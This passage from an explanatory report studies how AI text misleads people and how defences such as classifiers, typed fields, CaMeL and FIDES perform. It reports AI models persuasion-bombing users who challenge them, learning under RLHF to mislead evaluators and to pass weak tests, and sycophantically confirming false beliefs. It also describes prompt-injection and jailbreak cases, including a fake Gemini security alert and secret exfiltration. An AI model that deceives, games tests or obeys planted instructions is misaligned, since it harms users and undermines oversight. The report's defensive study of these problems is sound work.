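The accuracy rule was also an instruction to the model, so a hijacked or misaligned agent could ignore it. Some models resist misuse without the rule. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy in only 21% of conversations, despite instructions to do so, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88–97%. But an operator can't count on having a model that resists, and this trial tested whether models refuse to promote conspiracy theories. It didn't test whether agents are honest about their own work.

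Corrections worked better than the accuracy rule. After GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to below its original level.

But the correction came straight away, from people who knew that the AI had been lying. An operator would rarely have that help, and a correction that arrives after a payment has gone out doesn't bring the money back. Showing the operator the evidence before they decide is more useful. If the mail app showed the original message beside the summary, the manager could see that lunch was still on Thursday.

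## Field studies and incidents: people who check or act on an AI's answers

Many safeguards for AI agents depend on a person who reads the output and decides whether to act on it. A company may have an employee review an agent's report, approve its commands or confirm that a link is safe. The randomised trials measured how far AI text moves opinions, but their participants weren't responsible for catching mistakes. Other studies have found that people checking an AI's work often miss serious problems.

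### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

For *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and coded the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

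Seventy-two of the consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers, for instance by asking it to justify a suggestion or pointing out an inconsistency. The model tended to defend its original recommendation, and did so more intensely as they pushed back. It first added statistics that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

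Asking the model about its answer is the easiest way to check it, and many people do this first. But if the model responds to a challenge with a stronger argument whether its answer is right or wrong, the reply is not evidence either way. The extra material can also do harm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of data users didn't request could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

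The study has several limits. It coded what GPT-4 wrote, so it doesn't show how many consultants gave in. The consultants who pushed hardest may also have received the weakest answers, and anyone who asks for a justification will usually get one. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, which may be the whole group the 72 came from.

The education technology writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. The doubt about the task is more serious, because without a correct answer it is hard to tell stubbornness from a reasonable defence. The study is better evidence of how one older model responded to pressure than of how often such responses cause bad decisions.

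The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers and having a second model criticise the first. Checking outside the chat is the most dependable, since a company's accounts don't change when someone questions them.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers may have unintentionally trained models to be convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters can't spot a certain kind of mistake, the training doesn't discourage it.

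In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models that are now very old. One model chose between two answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked, which they could do by running it and writing their own tests.

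The evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with ratings collected for that task and once with general ratings from a public chatbot comparison site.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
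|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than the 50% an evaluator would average by tossing a coin to choose between the two options.

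The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the programs had become harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the few tests the students wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

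The programming result is less surprising given how the model was trained. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a choice meant to imitate how the students checked programs, so they in effect trained it to get past that kind of check. But a company that rewards an agent for passing a few visible tests creates the same incentive.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that analyzes a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

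Newer evidence shows that the incentive remains, but not that it has the same effect on current models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. A model trained to predict ratings for helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier replies higher. But developers now train on much besides human ratings, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

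### Mistakes with no visible sign

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly broken, or faulty in a way that still passed the automatic checks. Participants readily found the visible faults. They often missed the faults that passed the checks while remaining highly confident, in some cases because they had misread evidence of the fault.

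The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described the same habit. Some admitted they could spend a long time prompting and approving while checking only whether the final result seemed to work. One began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A company that measures oversight by counting clicks or minutes would probably overestimate the oversight in many of these sessions.

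Deliberate deception is harder to notice, because an attacker can avoid leaving an obvious error. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on nine realistic tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent helping to choose a candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident they could recognise AI risks.

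Technical experts were often more susceptible, apparently because they paid attention to the agent's process rather than its output. People who were already sceptical and relied on their own judgement noticed more attacks. The overall detection rate was low partly because participants were asked to finish a task and given no reason to expect an attack, as is normally the case for most operators.

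### How often people approve without reading

With an approval prompt, a user decides whether to allow an action, such as running a command, before an agent takes it. A fully sandboxed agent can't take such actions, but a person who copies a command from its answer and runs it makes the same decision. When people see too many approval prompts, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

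Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when a question seems worth considering.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

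The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers might have done better if the classifier had first removed most of the routine prompts, because they would then have seen prompts less often.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The 13.6% could therefore be too low for careful professionals. Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

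In an independent survey, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some actions without close review (61%, compared with 67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70%, compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents,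 since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. These answers are self-reported, and people may not remember prompts they barely read.

Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. The user had enabled automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompts didn't tell the user enough in 31.

 

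### Prompts and warnings that work better

A person can't judge a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. The approval prompt shows the command but not the script, which could contain anything. Showing the effects on the user's files would make the decision easier. In the developer survey, people who inspected diffs, which show which lines have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. This may be because careful people are more inclined both to inspect diffs and to review risky requests closely.

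Another approach is to ask the user fewer questions but get more precise answers. When an agent wants to email a report, many products offer only "allow once" or "always allow", and "always allow" may cover every future email. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the user specify which files the agent may attach and who may receive them, and asks again only when a request goes beyond those limits. On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, the system allowed 98.3% of harmless actions automatically and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it, but that doesn't show they chose sensible limits.

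People can set limits on an agent's actions badly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that got through. A company may therefore do better to have specialists write the most important limits and let users tighten them.

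Li, Dai and colleagues recommend that warnings interrupt the user's work and make the danger quick to verify. A warning that appears without interrupting can backfire, because it often makes the agent seem more transparent and so more trustworthy. ChatGPT's link warning fits this advice fairly well. According to OpenAI, it shows users the information that would be sent and asks them to confirm. Users need much less expertise to recognise their own address in a warning than to judge an unfamiliar link. But OpenAI hasn't published how often people confirm anyway, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the warning works.

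### Incidents in which the words were the whole attack

A link warning can't help when the harmful text contains no link. In July 2025 Marco Figueroa, of Mozilla's 0din bug bounty programme, described how an email could plant a false security alert in a summary written by Google's Gemini. The email contained instructions hidden from its recipient. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that their password had been compromised and a phone number to call for help, which would have connected them to the attacker.

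This was a demonstration, and Google said it had seen no evidence of real attacks of this kind and was adding defences. Figueroa suggested removing hidden text before the model reads an email, and scanning summaries for phone numbers, links and urgent warnings. Scanning summaries is practical because they rarely need to contain a security alert of their own.

The false alert is more believable because it appears in the summary, where it seems to come from Google. Many people would distrust the same warning in a stranger's email.

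In December 2025 the security firm Huntress described a real attack on a Mac user who had searched for ways to free up disk space and found a shared chatbot conversation among the top results. An attacker had produced the conversation and shared it publicly, but the page was on the chatbot company's genuine website and its text looked like ordinary technical help. The user followed the instructions, which installed malware that steals passwords and other data. Huntress found such conversations on both ChatGPT and Grok.

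A stronger sandbox around the chatbot would have changed nothing, because the malware got onto the victim's computer through a command the victim ran. Huntress advised companies to watch for the malware's behaviour afterwards, since visiting a well-known website and entering a command both look normal to security software. A chatbot company could also check conversations for risky commands before letting users share them publicly, though many legitimate answers to technical questions contain commands.

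### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In these incidents, an outsider used an AI's words to get a person to act. But in 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine acted on behalf of an AI system after doing nothing more than talk with it. He had begun chatting with LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, in autumn 2021 to test whether it produced hateful or discriminatory text. He came to believe it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own, and presented his case to Google's managers in April 2022.

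Google rejected his claim. That June, the *Washington Post* reported that Lemoine had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and had spoken to a representative of a congressional committee. He also published edited transcripts of the conversations. Google placed him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and fired him in July.

Google said its specialists had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, and most AI researchers who commented agreed. They pointed out that a model trained on human writing will write fluently about feelings whether or not it has any. Lemoine said he based his view on his religious beliefs, not on a scientific test.

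Lemoine's reasons for acting matter more here than whether he was right, because the question is what text can do. His case resembles the AI-box role-plays in that an insider broke his employer's rules for the sake of a system that could only write. He did so at the risk of his career, which a volunteer in a game doesn't face.

But there is little sign that LaMDA was pursuing a plan to win him over. Lemoine asked leading questions, including one that assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the *Post*'s reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine explained that she had treated it like a machine, so it had answered like one. That explanation undermines his evidence, since a system that adapts its answers to the questioner would have given him the answers he seemed to expect.

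A single case can't show how common this is, and other people at Google talked to LaMDA without reaching Lemoine's conclusion. The case does support having more than one person make important decisions about an AI system, since Lemoine's colleagues reviewed his evidence, disagreed with him, and kept control of the system.

### Distorted beliefs and decisions in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service, dated 12 to 19 December 2025, to find out how an AI affects its ordinary users. They looked for conversations that might leave the user with false beliefs (reality distortion), replace the user's values with the AI's judgements (value judgment distortion), or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values (action distortion).

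To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion might involve confirming a user's delusion, and severe action distortion would be a user handing over decisions in many areas of life.

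These ratings measure a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs or choices. The researchers separately looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
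| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the last column comes to about 720 for beliefs and 270 for actions. Some users appeared to adopt conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and then ended relationships or confronted people. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% in those about software development.

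Claude rarely had to pressure users into distorted beliefs. The most common cause was Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, and users often asked for its verdict or for a script to follow. With the consultants, GPT-4 did nearly the opposite and defended its own position when challenged. In both cases, asking the AI whether it was right was a poor way to check its answer.

The rates are uncertain, partly because severe cases are rare. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion. Undercounting is also likely, because the first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations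 with moderate or severe problems.

Chat logs also can't show what a user believed beforehand, whether they would have made the same decision without Claude, or what they did after closing the app. People who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so, and people with false beliefs usually don't know the beliefs are false. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound. That is reasonable for harm that leaves no trace in the chat, but some of the cases they counted may have had other causes.

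The researchers also found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users chose to rate. The users, the subjects they discussed or their reasons for giving feedback may have changed, so the trend doesn't show that Claude was getting worse.

The study covered one company's consumer service, so the low rate for software development is only mildly reassuring about operators. The classifiers were designed to detect delusions, moral dependence and personal decisions, not an employee approving a faulty program or believing a false summary. In the mailbox example, the log would contain a short, polite summary of the morning's email. The researchers would have to see the original message and the manager's email to forty people to discover that anything had gone wrong.

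## Tests of filters and restricted output formats

People often miss what is wrong with an agent's text, so many developers have software check it too. Some controls judge what the text means or contains. They include filters that search for passwords and other secrets, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, and other models that review the agent's work. Other controls restrict the text's format, for instance to plain text, a choice from a list, or a form with typed fields. The strictest also track which data went into each piece of text and limit where that text can be sent.

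### Classifiers for weapons information

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one of the best-measured output filters, though it covers a narrow subject. The classifiers protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, where one method gets detailed answers to a range of forbidden questions, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the manager in the mailbox example, the user here wants the harmful text, but the filter has the same task of stopping certain text from leaving.

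Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many example prompts and answers of each kind, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses these examples to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers.

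In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that could have been due to chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system in a public demonstration limited to chemical weapons. Four of them got past all eight questions, all in the last two days of the seven-day demonstration, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Attacking the demonstration was easier than a real attack would be, because an automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

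*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses an "exchange" classifier to read the prompt and answer together. Checking them separately had been a weakness, since a disguised answer can look harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer. Reading both also means that the strictest impossibility result doesn't apply to the exchange classifier.

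The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so later versions run a lighter check first and use a heavier one only on the conversations it flags. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier.

The table compares the four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

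| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | User requests refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly costs less, but it is less certain that it protects better. Its testers made far fewer attempts, so even if it were no better than the older type, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one flaw or none. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version by January 2026. The paid testers hadn't found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

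Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% more computation and reduces refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which would make the reduction about a third.

Attacks that got past the older classifiers also made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of hard science questions, but it scored 49% and 32% under two of these attacks. An attacker who needs precise instructions may therefore get unreliable ones.

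### Why the result doesn't carry over to false or persuasive text

The weapons classifiers work because the harm is in the words. Anthropic can describe forbidden content in advance, generate thousands of examples, and compare an answer with what an unprotected model would write. It can do none of this for a false statement such as "The staff lunch is on Friday", because the same sentence would be true in another week.

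A classifier that also read the mailbox might find the hidden instruction. But if the attacker's message only stated that the lunch had moved, it would contain no instruction. OpenAI made a similar point about filters on incoming text, saying that detecting a well-made attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter on the answer has the same problem unless it has access to the facts.

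Persuasion is hard to filter for a different reason: a filter strict enough to block it would also remove a lot of sound advice. Good recommendations are meant to persuade too, and in the trials on conspiracy theories, much of the persuasive effect remained when nearly all the claims were true. By contrast, blocking detailed weapons instructions has little effect on ordinary users, because few people have a legitimate need for them.

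A second model can check more than a classifier can. A developer could ask it to compare the summary with the original messages, which might catch an obvious misreading. But the second model would then also read the attacker's message, and could follow the instructions in it. For a related reason, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its Claude Code classifier reads. Removing the messages wouldn't work here, because the second model needs them to check the summary.

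A persistent attacker also gets repeated chances against any filter that estimates probabilities. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 16 attempts for an even chance of getting through. In practice attempts aren't independent, and a provider can investigate a user who keeps triggering the filter. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that filters and specially trained models that do well on fixed tests have often failed once attackers adapted to them, and that testing with adaptive attacks defeated many published defences in 2025.

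### Secrets that never appear in the answer

Data-loss filters have an easier task because secrets often have a recognisable form. These filters search outgoing text for known patterns, words such as "password", and strings too random to be ordinary writing. But they can only find secrets in the text they check, and an agent with tools may send a secret through a channel they don't check.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running one small model, Qwen2.5 7B. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send a secret to an attacker's address. The agent sent the secret in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those leaks, the answer shown to the user was harmless, so even a perfect filter on the answer would have missed them. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's address.

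This agent had a tool for making web requests, so its sandbox wasn't sealed. The experiment does show that checking an agent's answers can miss a leak. Without the tool, the secret could have left only in the agent's text, where a filter might have found it. The filter would have to check the raw text, including any addresses that the app hides when it displays the answer.

The 88% figure is also a poor estimate for real products. To get a clear baseline, Lan and colleagues put the secret directly in the agent's input, gave the agent few standing instructions and described the tool's format explicitly. They didn't test any larger models.

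The study also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, the agent leaked the secret in all 30 runs. Marking the web page as untrusted made no difference. An instruction to ignore commands in web content cut the leaks to 20, and combining the two cut them to 17. A list of permitted sites prevented every leak, although the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. For this small model, blocking the request in software worked much better than asking the model to keep data and instructions apart.

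The results for data-loss filters are harder to interpret and are weaker evidence than the allow-list results. No secrets leaked when Lan and colleagues used a keyword filter or one that looked for random-looking strings, but the agent attempted a leak in only seven runs with the keyword filter and in none with the other. A filter that acts after the agent has written a request shouldn't change how often the agent tries to leak a secret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was on, but it is unclear how the model could have detected the filter.

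### Typed fields and the mailbox example

Restricting the format of an answer doesn't require recognising an attack. Allowing only plain text removes images and links, which prevents the display leaks described earlier, but plain text can still contain a false claim or an instruction to another model. Typed fields are stricter because they allow no free text.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. In each, a "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material, and a "privileged" model decides what to do. The quarantined model can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The developer also limits how many values this model can send at once, since a long list of numbers could encode a message.

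The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's reply into a list of suggested time slots, and the privileged model compares these with the user's calendar. The privileged model never reads the reply, so a request in it for the user's private appointments has no effect. No attack succeeded against this agent or the other two, which shopped online and fixed software bugs.

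The mailbox assistant could work similarly. It would report on the staff lunch by choosing one of six values: "no change" or a day from Monday to Friday. The mail app would turn that value into a sentence. A choice of six carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so the outsider could no longer use the summary to show the manager a link, a fake security alert, an argument or a supplier's new bank details. The ticketing system would receive only a day, with no text that a model could follow as an instruction.

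But the hidden message leads the assistant to choose Friday, and the software accepts it because it is one of the six values. The false date may even look more official because the app wrote the sentence. Jacob and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope because false information doesn't replace the agent's task with a different one.

Comparing several sources can limit the influence of a dishonest one. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, and the privileged model uses the median across reviews. One dishonest review among twenty hardly moves the median, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews controls it. This method can't be used in the lunch example because there is only one organiser.

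The mail app could instead require the assistant to give the number of the message that mentioned the change. The app would look up the sender in its own records and refuse to change the day if the sender wasn't the organiser. This would stop the outsider unless they had taken over the organiser's account. It wouldn't stop the assistant from misreading the organiser's message.

Typed fields also lose any information that doesn't fit them. If the organiser writes that the lunch will move only if the room is taken, none of the six values is right. The developer can add a seventh value, but only for a case they anticipate.

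### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't rewrite

Software can check sources routinely if it records where every value came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does this for agents that use tools. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

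1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and document name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A quarantined model with no tools reads the notes and returns the address and the name.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, stores those values without showing them to the privileged model. It tags each one with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.
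4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send the document to a known contact but ask the user about an unfamiliar address.

Planted text in the notes can't add a step, because CaMeL writes the program before it reads the notes. But the text could still replace Bob's address with the attacker's. Willison's 2023 design, which separated the two models in the same way, had this weakness, and CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to address it.

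CaMeL's quarantined model is in effect a fully sandboxed agent, and the rest of CaMeL controls its output. These controls can be more specific than a sandbox's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that allows email also allows an email that an attacker has prompted, whereas CaMeL checks each message's data and recipient.

CaMeL has stopped nearly every attack in later tests, but it has often left many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, which may have affected CaMeL's score.

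In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models and on teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate on one set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are probably better at writing a complete plan before seeing any of the data.

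The tests also found that when one CaMeL agent put outside text into a request to another, the second agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every remaining success exploited this weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depended on outside data. After this change, no attack succeeded, but usefulness on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

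These figures come from runs without the policies in step 4, so they measure whether an attacker could change the plan, not whether the attacker could swap an address. All 949 attacks also failed against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as immunity, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model. The main argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried, which a test on a fixed list can't measure.

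The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from choosing between options the manager has already approved. Suppose the manager asks for the room to be rebooked if the lunch has moved. The program will contain that condition, and the false "Friday" will satisfy it, so the room will be rebooked even though the attacker hasn't added a step.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent plan as it goes. It controls information flow, meaning which data can influence which actions and who can receive it:

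1. Every piece of data gets one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it.
2. If a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it out of sight and gives the planning model only a name for it.
3. A quarantined model can answer questions about the stored data, in a restricted format if necessary. Its answer inherits the data's labels.
4. Before an important action, the software checks that only trusted material led to it. Before sending anything out, it can also check that every recipient may read it.

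Combining data makes the labels stricter. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one message, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either message is. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line system for agents, builds on the same kind of labels and rules.

Costa and colleagues also describe an assistant that looks for meeting requests in email. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. A policy can allow the assistant to create a calendar entry based on this answer because an attacker has little room to hide an instruction in one bit, though the attacker could still change a no to a yes.

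On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES. Attacks that only altered a text, without redirecting the agent or breaking a confidentiality rule, didn't count as successes. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a planted instruction could make a summary empty. A false lunch date would get into the summary in the same way. A stricter policy could stop the agent from sending any summary of untrusted mail, but then the manager wouldn't get one.

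FIDES also controls only direct flows of data, so someone who could see which actions the agent took might infer a little about what it had read.

### The cost in usefulness

Adding only the rules to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack that counted, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The table shows how much of that loss FIDES recovered. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must read the data before choosing its next step.

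| Type of task | Completed with no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 44% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 43% |

FIDES lost about 46 points in banking and Slack, where the steps often depend on the data, but only 16 in office work. Many of the banking failures were intended. A user may want the agent to open a file and follow the payment instructions in it, but the rules can't distinguish this from an attack that has the agent do the same thing.

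Some of the other losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored data. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The version that Costa and colleagues tested also left out the restricted formats, which might have allowed it to complete some tasks that need only a yes or no from untrusted text. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, and the results for CaMeL suggest that current models would lose fewer tasks.

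Better models won't remove all the drawbacks of these defenses. Willison quotes a 2025 paper whose design patterns for securing agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The paper presents this limit as a worthwhile trade for security. People also have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can. Policies that are too strict also bring back approval fatigue.

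Summarising a mailbox is one of the easiest tasks to protect this way, because the agent follows the same steps whatever the messages contain. It reads them, summarises them and shows the result. The developer can fix this plan in advance with almost no loss of function, though doing so doesn't make the summary more accurate.
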